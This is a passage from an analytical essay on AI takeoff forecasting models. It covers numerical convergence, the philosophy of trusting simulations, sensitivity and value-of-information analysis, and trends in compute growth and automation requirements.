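Climate modellers have a more direct test. LinkedEarth's *Solver Selection Guide*, written for a package of simple climate models, states the package's error tolerances and explains why they are stricter than the usual defaults. With the defaults, a temperature that has already settled can appear to drift by a few thousandths of a degree. The guide tells users to run the same model with both sets of tolerances and compare the results. Takeoff modellers could run a similar test by halving the time step, and publish how far the headline date moves.

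Such a test would not settle whether the program's rules are sensible. An outside reader of Davidson's model noticed that raising the compute needed for full automation, without changing the 20 per cent threshold, made 6 per cent automation arrive sooner. In the model, investors recognise AI's potential when automation reaches 6 per cent, so making full automation harder brought investment forward. The reader looked in the code for an explanation.

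A program would behave this way if it drew a line through the compute requirements for 20 and 100 per cent and extended it below 20 per cent. Raising the requirement for 100 per cent makes the line steeper, which lowers the requirement at 6 per cent. The program would still pass a convergence check, because it would be following its rule exactly.

### Whether a program inherits warrant

Most people who see a takeoff trajectory will never test the code, so they rely on the modellers, the mathematics and the computer. Philosophers disagree about whether this reliance gives them warrant, which is whatever entitles someone to hold a belief, even if they cannot state the reason.

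The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that, other things being equal, people may rely on their senses and on what others tell them without first gathering evidence that these sources are reliable. He calls this kind of warrant an entitlement. Without it, people would have to give up most of what they ordinarily know.

Burge applies the idea to mathematical proofs that rely on computers. Someone following a long proof on paper relies on her memory to preserve the earlier steps, but the proof does not then depend on observations about how good her memory is. Burge thinks a computer can likewise be a transparent conveyor, which passes on the warrant of the mathematics without requiring another kind of warrant. The result can then be a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on observation.

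Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended this approach to scientific simulations in 2014. In their account, warrant passes along a chain from the experts who build a simulation, the methods they use and the mathematics behind them. They compare this to a shop with an electronic till. A clerk who only needs to collect the sum on the display can rely on the till. The manager, who wants customers to pay for what is in their baskets, has to make sure the till works, though she may be entitled to rely on the company that supplied it.

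Barberousse and Vorms leave verification and validation out of their analysis because they are interested in kinds of warrant that are hard to make explicit. Beisbart defended a related view in 2017. He argues that because simulations are complex and draw on the work of many experts, it is reasonable to trust them on the assumption that they work, much as people trust testimony.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado rejected both extensions in 2019. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have two main objections:

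1. Simulations are not transparent conveyors. They involve approximations, engineering choices and particular machines, so trusting the output requires evidence about how well these work. Complex simulations also often combine parts in new ways that nobody has tested.
2. It is unclear how an artefact could inherit the warrant of its makers or their methods. We do not trust a person's calculations just because we trust mathematics. We want evidence that the person calculates well.

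The S² example supports them, because its result is unjustified even though each ingredient is justified. The equation has an exact solution, Euler's method is a standard technique, and the program can implement it correctly, yet the output at t = 0.9 is less than half the true value.

A defender of entitlement could fairly reply that a competent modeller would have chosen a shorter step, so the justification failed with the expert. But then the user's trust depends on whether this modeller checked this program, and the user needs some evidence of that, such as a published convergence check.

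Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, explains how an entitlement can be lost. A driver with a green light may assume that the cars facing a red light will stop, but she loses this entitlement if she sees one swerving. Alvarado thinks science needs more than everyday entitlement in any case, because otherwise scientists who trust a simulation they cannot inspect would be in the same position as worshippers who trust an oracle.

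The Full Takeoff Model's repository carries a warning that the code is a work in progress, needs cleaning up and is not recommended reading for now. Untidy code can still be correct, so the warning is weaker evidence of error than a visible malfunction would be. But it gives even someone who accepts Burge's view a reason to ask for a test before relying on the output.

According to Alvarado, a simulation can serve as a scientific instrument only if it has strong theory, well-prepared data and empirical evidence for its results. Takeoff models do badly on all three, because their growth law is disputed, many of their inputs are guesses, and no one has observed full automation.

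Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an alternative in 2018 called computational reliabilism. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produces them mostly gives true results. Researchers do not need to understand how the process works internally. They can look for indicators of reliability, such as formal checks, performance measures, expert skill and good research practices, as long as these indicators are themselves reliable.

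Durán and Formanek require more than an assumption that the simulation works, but critics see gaps in their account. Each indicator needs support from something else reliable, and Durán and Formanek leave open where that chain ends. Symons and Jack Horner also argued in 2014 that software errors do not follow the patterns that ordinary statistics assumes. A program that works on a sample of cases may fail badly on a branch that the sample missed, and a typical scientific program has more than 100 million possible paths. Alvarado adds that judging an instrument's reliability requires knowing how it fails, which means examining its internal workings.

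The objection about untested paths is weaker for small programs. A careful reader can check all four lines of Forethought's model. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so testing just a high and a low value of each in every combination would take about 8.6 billion runs. METR (2026) published a simpler model based on it, partly to be easier to understand. That model has 8 parameters, so the same test takes 256 runs.

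Reliabilism is a good standard for verification. A takeoff program can build up a record of solving equations whose answers are known, and users can reasonably rely on that record for similar equations. But no takeoff has happened yet, so the program cannot have a record of forecasting them.

### When the steps are real

So far, the continuous equation has been the standard for judging the program. But the equation may itself be the approximation, because AI companies improve their systems in steps, through training runs and model releases that take time.

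Ord illustrates this with a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. At 30 metres, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. At shorter distances the steps are too brief to notice and a continuous equation works well, but some of the loops in AI research take months or years.

Ord therefore also models progress as a sequence of generations, in which each generation of AI determines how much better the next one is. With a fixed time per generation, this is the same calculation as Euler's method. If a generation takes 0.1 units of time in the S² example, then 6.13 is the correct value at t = 1, and the equation's infinite value is wrong. Shortening the step below 0.1 would then approximate the equation more closely but describe AI development less accurately.

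A growth curve cannot become infinite after finitely many generations, however much each one improves. Growth can therefore become infinite in a finite time only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time still grows without limit, whereas if each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time. In Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then again in one year because they now run twice as fast, then in six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

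Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get close to zero. Improving the software tools around a model may take seconds, but designing a better training method could take months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and then level off.

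Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* lists two major obstacles to such an explosion, the months needed to train each new generation of AI and limited compute for experiments, and predicts that both will slow progress.

Adding a training delay to the worked run of Forethought's other model shows how much such a delay could matter. The original run makes every software gain available to the AI researchers at once. With a delay, the gains would reach them only when the company releases a newly trained generation, every three or six months. Between releases, ideas keep getting harder to find but the researchers stay the same, so each doubling takes 2^(p/r) times as long as the one before, instead of 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times. At each release, the researchers catch up with the software and the doubling time drops.

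| Month | Doublings with no delay | New generation every 3 months | New generation every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 21 | 15 | 13 |
| 12 | 23 | 19 | 15 |

Without a delay, the first year contains 5.75 years of software progress at the old pace. Releases every three months reduce this to 4.75 years, and releases every six months reduce it to 3.75 years. Progress is still several times faster than before automation because the high initial speed-up does not depend on retraining. These figures use an illustrative value of 0.3 for p, and the delays would reduce progress more if p were higher.

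The table probably overstates the delay for any given release schedule, because companies can pass on some gains without training a new model from scratch, for example by fine-tuning the current one or giving it better tools. A modeller who wants to include the delay therefore needs to measure both the time between generations and the share of software gains that reaches AI researchers before the next generation is ready.

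## How to tell which inputs need measurement

Researchers cannot measure every input of a takeoff model, and some inputs are not worth the effort. For someone facing a decision, an input needs measurement if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's output changes substantially as the input moves across its plausible range.
2. Present evidence leaves that range wide.
3. The change in output would alter the decision.

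The size of the world's labour force, an input to GATE, fails the second condition because official statistics already measure it. The distance to the limits of software clearly meets that condition, but it seemed to fail the first because multiplying one guess behind it by 100,000 added only five doublings to the first year of the worked run. Whether it actually fails depends on how one tests an input's influence.

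### Testing an input's influence

The simplest method is one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The modeller varies each input across its range in turn, holding the others at their default values, and records how much the output changes. The figure of five doublings was calculated this way. Its weakness is that it measures an input's influence only when all the others are at their defaults. The table shows the effect of the same change in the limit for three starting values of r, the return to research, with an initial speed-up of 8 in every run.

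| Starting value of r | First-year doublings, limit 36 doublings away | First-year doublings, limit 53 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 28 |
| 2.4 | 36 | 51 |

If r is 0.6, progress slows long before software gets near either limit, so the choice of limit makes no difference in the first year. If r is 2.4, software reaches the nearer limit just before the year ends, and using the farther limit instead adds 15 doublings.

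A variance-based analysis varies the inputs together and divides the variation in the output among them. If the six runs in the table are equally likely, the average result is 11 doublings for the lowest r, 25.5 for the middle one and 43.5 for the highest, and the spread of these averages accounts for 89 per cent of the total variance. The averages for the two limits are 23.3 and 30, and their spread accounts for 6 per cent. The other 5 per cent is interaction, because the effect of the limit depends on r. The limit's separate share of 6 per cent therefore leaves out nearly half of its influence.

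Most models have too many inputs to run every combination of values, so modellers give each input a probability distribution and use Monte Carlo sampling. They can then use the samples to estimate how much of the variance in the output each input accounts for, or count how often takeoff is fast.

Extra samples make that count more precise, but they don't improve the distributions it is based on. With 10,000 runs, a reported probability of 60 per cent has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. But the distributions are often guesses, and another modeller might guess differently. If the three values of r in the table are equally likely, the chance of at least 20 doublings in the first year is 67 per cent. If the lowest value is as likely as the other two together, the chance is 50 per cent. Each figure reflects a forecaster's beliefs about r, and running the program a million times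 would not show which forecaster is right.

Variance shares depend on the same guesses. If good data fixed r at 1.2, the limit would account for all the remaining variation in the table, even though nothing about the limit had changed.

### The published rankings

Epoch AI published a ranking of the Full Takeoff Model's inputs, which it calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis". According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, written by a reviewer of Davidson's report, the analysis varies one input at a time and keeps the rest at their defaults. The reviewer asked for the effect of each input averaged over the possible values of the others, the same average for pairs of inputs, and the correlation between each input and the results across all Monte Carlo runs. These correlations can mislead, because an input with no effect of its own will still correlate with the result if the modeller's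 distributions link it to one that has an effect.

The reviewer thinks the FLOP gap is probably the most important input. The reviewer also notes that a shorter gap can, counter-intuitively, mean a later date for full automation, an effect that recurs in Davidson's report. This happens because users of the model set the compute needed for full automation separately. Shortening the gap then raises the compute needed for the first 20 per cent of tasks, so AI starts helping with research later.

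Suppose that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP of effective compute and that the largest training run today uses 10^28. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year until AI can do 20 per cent of tasks, and a hundredfold a year after that.

| FLOP gap | Compute for 20 per cent of tasks | Years until 20 per cent | Length of takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^32 | 4 | 2 years | 6 |
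| 100 | 10^34 | 6 | 1 year | 7 |

The shorter gap halves the length of takeoff but delays full automation by a year. That is worse for a government worried about having too little time to react during takeoff, but better for one worried about how soon full automation arrives. Anyone ranking the inputs therefore has to state which output the ranking is for.

The AI Futures Model's developers also published a sensitivity analysis, and they gave the five most influential inputs the main sliders on the model's website. A public summary of the analysis names three inputs that strongly affect the date of full coding automation:

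- the change in difficulty from one doubling of the time horizon to the next;
- the present doubling time;
- the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's coding staff.

The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other inputs could each extend it beyond six and a half years. The first one listed in the summary is the gap between AI that matches the best AI researchers and AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work.

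The first input on that list could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the input's value. His own model leaves out time horizons and takes the growth of software efficiency as a direct input.

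Kwa tested each of his inputs while sampling the others from their distributions, much as Davidson's reviewer had recommended. Two inputs delayed the date of 99 per cent automation far more than the rest:

- β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, which he put between 0.3 and 1;
- the gain in effective compute needed to raise the automated share of AI research from 50 to 73 per cent, which he put between factors of about 4.5 and 67.

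Even a β of 0.9 moved the median date only from 2032 to 2034. The second input had to exceed a factor of 37 to push the date into 2036, and Kwa concludes that a later date would need high values of both inputs. The division of research between labour and compute had little effect because both grow quickly in the model.

Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses. One commenter thought the model assigned an implausibly high probability to AI automating 99 per cent of AI research before 2040. The commenter also doubted that measuring uplift, the factor by which AI raises research output, would narrow the uncertainty as much as Kwa hoped. The first objection illustrates the limits of sampling, because a model whose ranges are too narrow or whose equations are wrong can assign a high probability to a date that no observation supports.

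The two models also imply quite different priorities for measurement. The input that most affects the date of coding automation in the AI Futures Model does not exist in Kwa's model. β appears in both, and in the growth law behind most other takeoff models, so evidence about it would be useful whichever model turns out to be better.

### What a ranking cannot find

A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that someone varies. Davidson's model had a setting for the trade-off between training and running AI, which lets a company get better answers from a less trained system by using more compute each time it runs. The setting was off by default. The reviewer found that the results were very sensitive to this trade-off and thought real companies were likely to use it, so they concluded that Davidson should turn the setting on.

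The form of the equations can matter as much as any number in them. Davidson's model multiplies compute by software efficiency, so a new method that doubles efficiency has the same proportional effect at any scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites measurements showing that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as compute increased. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the advantage would grow by a factor of about 150, and three such advances would together contribute a factor of several million. Varying the existing inputs one by one would not reveal this effect, because the model has no input for how an advance's benefit changes with scale.

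To test a structural assumption, modellers have to write a second version of the model and compare the results. The AI 2027 forecasters did something like this when they replaced their 2025 timeline model. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) compares the two at their median inputs. The date for a superhuman coder, an AI equivalent to giving a company 30 copies of its best coder for every coder it employs, each working 30 times as fast, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters divide the five years roughly as follows:

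| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before superhuman coders | 2 years |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from changes in what the equations represent. The forecasters had not realised that their old model assumed software progress does not get harder, so if AI doubled the pace of research, the pace stayed doubled forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before superhuman coders. Better measurements of the old model's inputs would not have corrected either mistake.

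### The curve in AI 2027's timeline model

One of the old model's two methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate and extended it until it reached the level of a superhuman coder. The model's most disputed assumption was how the time horizon would grow. In 2025 a computational physicist examined the code and published a long critique. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they gave a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, 45 per cent to faster growth and 10 per cent to slower growth.

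In the faster case, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, so n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. This total stays below 45 months however large n becomes, so the time horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start.

The physicist's main objection was that this happens whatever the starting value. Two of the forecasters chose thresholds of 1.5 months and 10 years for a superhuman coder, and the table shows how long the curve takes to reach each, counting 167 working hours to a month. These times exclude the further speed-up the forecasters added for AI's help with research.

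| Starting time horizon | Threshold | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter | All doublings equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45 months | 206 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 45 months | 234 months |

If each doubling of task length takes the same amount of time, AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would need more than 13 extra years to catch up, compared with 8 to 16 extra months if each doubling is faster than the last. Another reader put 15 nanoseconds into the actual simulation and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

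Nobody believes in the nanosecond case. One of the forecasters accepted that the simulation's result was probably wrong there, and replied that they would have given steep curves much less weight if AI had really been at that level. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but the first two rows of the table contain only values that the forecasters used. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which the shrinking doublings reduce to a difference of eight months. A sensitivity analysis on that curve would have ranked the threshold as fairly unimportant because of the curve's assumed shape.

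The simulation kept the 10 per cent figure fixed. The curve would become vertical after 7.5 years at 5 per cent, and after 2.5 years at 15 per cent. The Monte Carlo runs therefore left out the uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model.

The physicist also showed that the data could not determine the shape of the curve. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The physicist then applied the formula for AI's help with research to past years. It implied that progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent. This kind of test needs no new data, but it may be of limited use for newer models, since Kwa thinks there was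 too little automation before 2025 to test his model.

Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027. They thanked the physicist, paid a $500 reward for the errors found, and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical results. But they rejected the demand to leave out factors that had no data. They thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible, and more plausible than the physicist's alternative curve. Even without faster-than-exponential growth, they said, their model gave a more than 10 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

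A forecaster who leaves out a factor for lack of data still assumes something about it. Assuming that every doubling takes the same time is as much a choice about the curve's shape as assuming that each takes less time than the last. The physicist was still right that the choice of shape determined much of the result and that there was little evidence for it.

The later model fixes some of these faults. It ties time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so growth slows if companies run short of chips or researchers, and it varies how much each doubling shrinks. Lifland now gives faster-than-exponential growth a probability of about 90 per cent. His main argument, as he told AXRP, is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

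This argument supports an eventual departure from the exponential but does not establish when it will happen or how strong it will be. Lifland set the strength mainly by intuition, with some weight on past data. He wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed to him, without checking what those judgements implied for the forecast, and fitted the curve to them. In the *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update*, Kokotajlo reports that replacing the curve with a pure exponential delays his date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, the date becomes 2030.

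The shape of the curve thus meets the first two conditions for measurement. AI's success rate now falls steeply as tasks get longer. Under Lifland's theory, if AI is on its way to an unlimited time horizon, that fall should become gentler before the horizon rises sharply. Lifland thinks this change may not have started yet. Researchers would need many long tasks to detect it, and Kokotajlo worries that such tasks are becoming too expensive for METR to keep building.

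### What a measurement is worth

A measurement that would move a forecast by years is still worthless to a policymaker who would act the same way whatever the result. Suppose preparing for a fast takeoff costs a government 10 and prevents all losses from it. Without preparation, the government loses 100 in a fast takeoff and nothing in a slow one. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected loss without preparation is 100p, so the government should prepare whenever p is above 0.1.

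When p is 0.2, the government prepares and pays 10. If it knew in advance which kind of takeoff was coming, it would prepare only for a fast one and pay 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8, and no study could be worth more to this government at that p. The value of perfect knowledge peaks at 9 when p is 0.1, where preparing and not preparing have the same expected cost.

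Real measurements concern a single input and shift p only part of the way. Consider two inputs that a study could settle completely:

- Settling the first input would move p to either 0.15 or 0.3. The government should prepare in both cases, so the study is worth nothing for this decision, although one answer implies twice the risk of the other.
- Settling the second input would move p to either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal chances. At 0.05 the government would skip the preparations and accept an expected loss of 5. Its average cost falls from 10 to 7.5, so the study is worth 2.5.

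The value of a measurement also depends on its precision. If p is 0.2, a study that identifies the kind of takeoff correctly 80 per cent of the time is worth 2.8. A study that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the probability of a fast takeoff is still 0.14 after a finding of "slow", and the government prepares anyway. An imprecise estimate of r or of the FLOP gap can also leave the decision unchanged, even if it interests modellers.

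The value of a study also depends on the decision. If preparing costs 20 instead of 10, the government should prepare only when p is above 0.2. The input that moves p to 0.15 or 0.3 now affects that choice, and settling it is worth about 3.3. A government may therefore need a measurement when preparations are expensive that it could skip when they are cheap.

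## Growth of compute and the level needed for automation

In most takeoff models, the date when AI can do a given share of human work depends largely on how fast effective compute grows and how much of it that level of automation requires. Suppose full automation requires a training run with 10^36 FLOP of effective compute, the largest run so far used 10^30, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The largest run is six orders of magnitude short, so full automation is six years away, or less if AI speeds up research in the meantime. If growth is threefold a year, it is nearly 13 years away. If growth is tenfold but the requirement is 100 times lower, it is four years away.

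Researchers have measured growth in several ways. Nobody has observed the requirement.

### Growth so far

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run Epoch lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies have since released much more capable models, but they rarely disclose their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and ask companies to publish the compute they use for post-training, which refines a model after its main training run.

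Chips are better documented because their makers report sales to investors. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate based on financial disclosures and unit sales. Epoch AI converts each type of chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 and finds that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

A newer figure from Epoch AI is lower, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that both figures describe the computing capacity sold each quarter, but the older one includes 2023, when new capacity grew roughly sixfold. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate.

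Other series track individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, as they used more and better chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at about 80,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months.

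| Series | Growth per year | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5 times (4 to 6) | Since 2020 | Estimates for each model, uncertain after 2024 |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | 3.3 times (2.7 to 4.1) | Since 2022 | Company disclosures and unit sales |
| AI computing capacity added per quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 | Epoch AI's newer chip series |
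| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 | Estimates for each site |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | Since mid-2024 | Estimates for each site |

The last two rows imply that computing power per watt at the record sites has improved by about 40 per cent a year. Neither row covers the whole industry. In September 2026, Epoch AI's data covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

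Spending is harder to track. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from public filings of what several AI companies spend on research compute, but they give no series over time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a series for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, but only for OpenAI. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

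None of these series shows how much compute went into a particular closed model from 2026. A company can have a million chips and use most of them to serve customers or run experiments, so chip sales give only an upper bound on the size of a training run.

### Limits of money, chips and power

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, so the largest runs must have used a growing share of the world's capacity or lasted longer. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year while capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share has to double every year. A company whose largest run uses a tenth of the available capacity could sustain fivefold growth for just over three years, or for about five and a half years if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless runs get longer.

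Davidson included this limit in the model in his report for Open Philanthropy. He guessed that after investors "wake up", world spending on AI compute would double about every three years, and the largest training run would take a rapidly rising share of it until that share reached a cap. In a simplified calculation that assumes no help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year before that share reaches its cap and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. He also capped spending on the largest run at about 1 per cent of world output, or roughly $1 trillion.

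Recent growth has been faster than that. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year, so effective compute has grown fifteenfold a year. Davidson's caps may still be right, because they have not yet been tested in the years since he wrote.

Power and capital could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. If the record capacity doubles every ten months, a 10-gigawatt site would follow less than three years after a 1-gigawatt one. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, it would cost about $320 billion. Local opposition could also slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled for this reason in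 the first three months of 2026.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. They make three assumptions:

1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute.
2. Algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones law, with compute for experiments in place of researchers.
3. Compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate.

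Once algorithmic progress has adjusted to the growth of compute, these assumptions give:

growth rate of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same. More compute lengthens the time horizon directly (the 1 in the bracket) and indirectly by improving algorithms (the λ/β term). If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

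To check that γ is roughly constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are trained in nearly the same way, so compute accounts for most of the difference between them. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 per cent. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude. But they inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

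They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press, in which growth slows after about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

The slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months for two years and every eight months after that. A milestone six doublings away still takes two years, but one 12 doublings away takes six years instead of four, and one 15 doublings away takes eight years instead of five.

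The delays are longer if the levelling off in large models is real. Letting γ fall as compute rises increased the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the equation made less difference. With them included, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The forecast holds only if AI researchers cannot speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume this by making compute the only input to research. Their forecast therefore assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, and cannot show that this assumption is true.

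Recent history also counts against strict proportionality. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the capabilities of the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024. The paper estimates that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the growth rate of time horizons should also have nearly doubled. If compute alone had caused this, annual growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold to about 23-fold, and the published series show no increase close to that size.

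Ho and colleagues put the break several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these models did not start the faster trend. But Ho and colleagues think reasoning models probably explain why progress after September 2024 was faster than the earlier trend implied. Reasoning models use extra inference compute, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out of their series. A slowdown in training compute would probably still delay long time horizons, but a new method could offset some of the delay.

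### The training requirement and the FLOP gap

Davidson's median estimate is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This assumes that experts in 2020 had two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design the training run. He took his range of estimates from the biological anchors framework, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a guide.

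The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* distrusts comparisons between artificial networks and the brain, and says it would not be surprising if artificial networks could match the brain with 1 per cent as many connections. No one has trained such a system, so nobody can directly test the comparisons or the reviewer's view.

The FLOP gap then determines how much less compute is enough for 20 per cent of tasks. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, which puts the 20 per cent level at 10^32 FLOP, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. His main evidence was as follows:

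- **Language models.** GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. He also projected that future GPT models would solve some language benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others.
- **Brains.** People with brains 10 per cent larger score about 5 IQ points higher. Extrapolated, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, which Davidson thought enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, so this suggests a gap of about 100.
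- **Length of tasks.** If easy jobs need training on tasks of a few seconds and hard ones need training on tasks of a month, the gap exceeds 100,000.
- **Workplace obstacles.** If companies find it hard to hand over only part of a job, AI may have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it is useful at all. That would make the gap smaller.

The reviewer objected that some of this evidence contains "category errors". The FLOP gap compares the useful tasks that are easiest for AI with those that are hardest, so evidence about skill at a single task can make the gap look too large or too small. In Go, for example, only the best players earn a living, so the range of compute between beginner and champion is much wider than the economically useful range. But Go also provides no evidence about how much harder other work is for AI. AI has passed the best humans at some tasks while barely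 starting on others.

The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combined the evidence. Several of his figures are lower bounds, because the tasks compared are less varied than those in the whole economy. If three lines of evidence show that the gap is at least 100, 10,000 and 100,000 respectively, averaging the exponents gives about 5,000, which is below two of the three bounds. One should instead use the largest bound one believes.

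This criticism is sound and suggests a gap larger than 10,000 if the bounds are reliable. The workplace obstacles suggest a smaller gap, but Davidson had no data on how large they are. His simulations also reduced the median gap to about 2,000, because he discarded combinations in which the gap was too large for the training requirement.

Progress since 2020 offers only a rough test because, as Davidson admits, it is hard to measure what share of tasks AI could do. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 100 million, AI would have been able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks at 10^28 FLOP, which Grok 4 had passed. By Davidson's estimate, such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable. Anyone who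 thinks the AI of mid-2025 fell well short of that has reason to reject this combination of requirement and gap.

The next table combines the growth of compute with the level needed for automation. It starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025, uses Davidson's best guesses for the two levels and leaves out any help from AI. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and each row applies one estimate from 2020 onwards.

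| Growth of training compute | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Years to 20 per cent of tasks (10^32) | Years to all tasks (10^36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 3 times a year | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 2.5 times a year | 10 times a year | 0.2 | 3.1 |

With the same requirement, full automation arrives anywhere from about the start of 2028 to mid-2033. The estimate of algorithmic efficiency matters most because it affects both the starting point and the growth rate. A requirement 10,000 times higher would delay every date in the last column by 2.4 to 4.6 years.

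### Time horizons as the requirement

According to AI Futures Project, the AI Futures Model sets the effective compute required using a time horizon rather than the brain. The forecasters choose the time horizon they expect an automated coder to have, where an automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

If Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity, γ, is 0.45, tripling the time horizon takes about 11 times as much effective compute.

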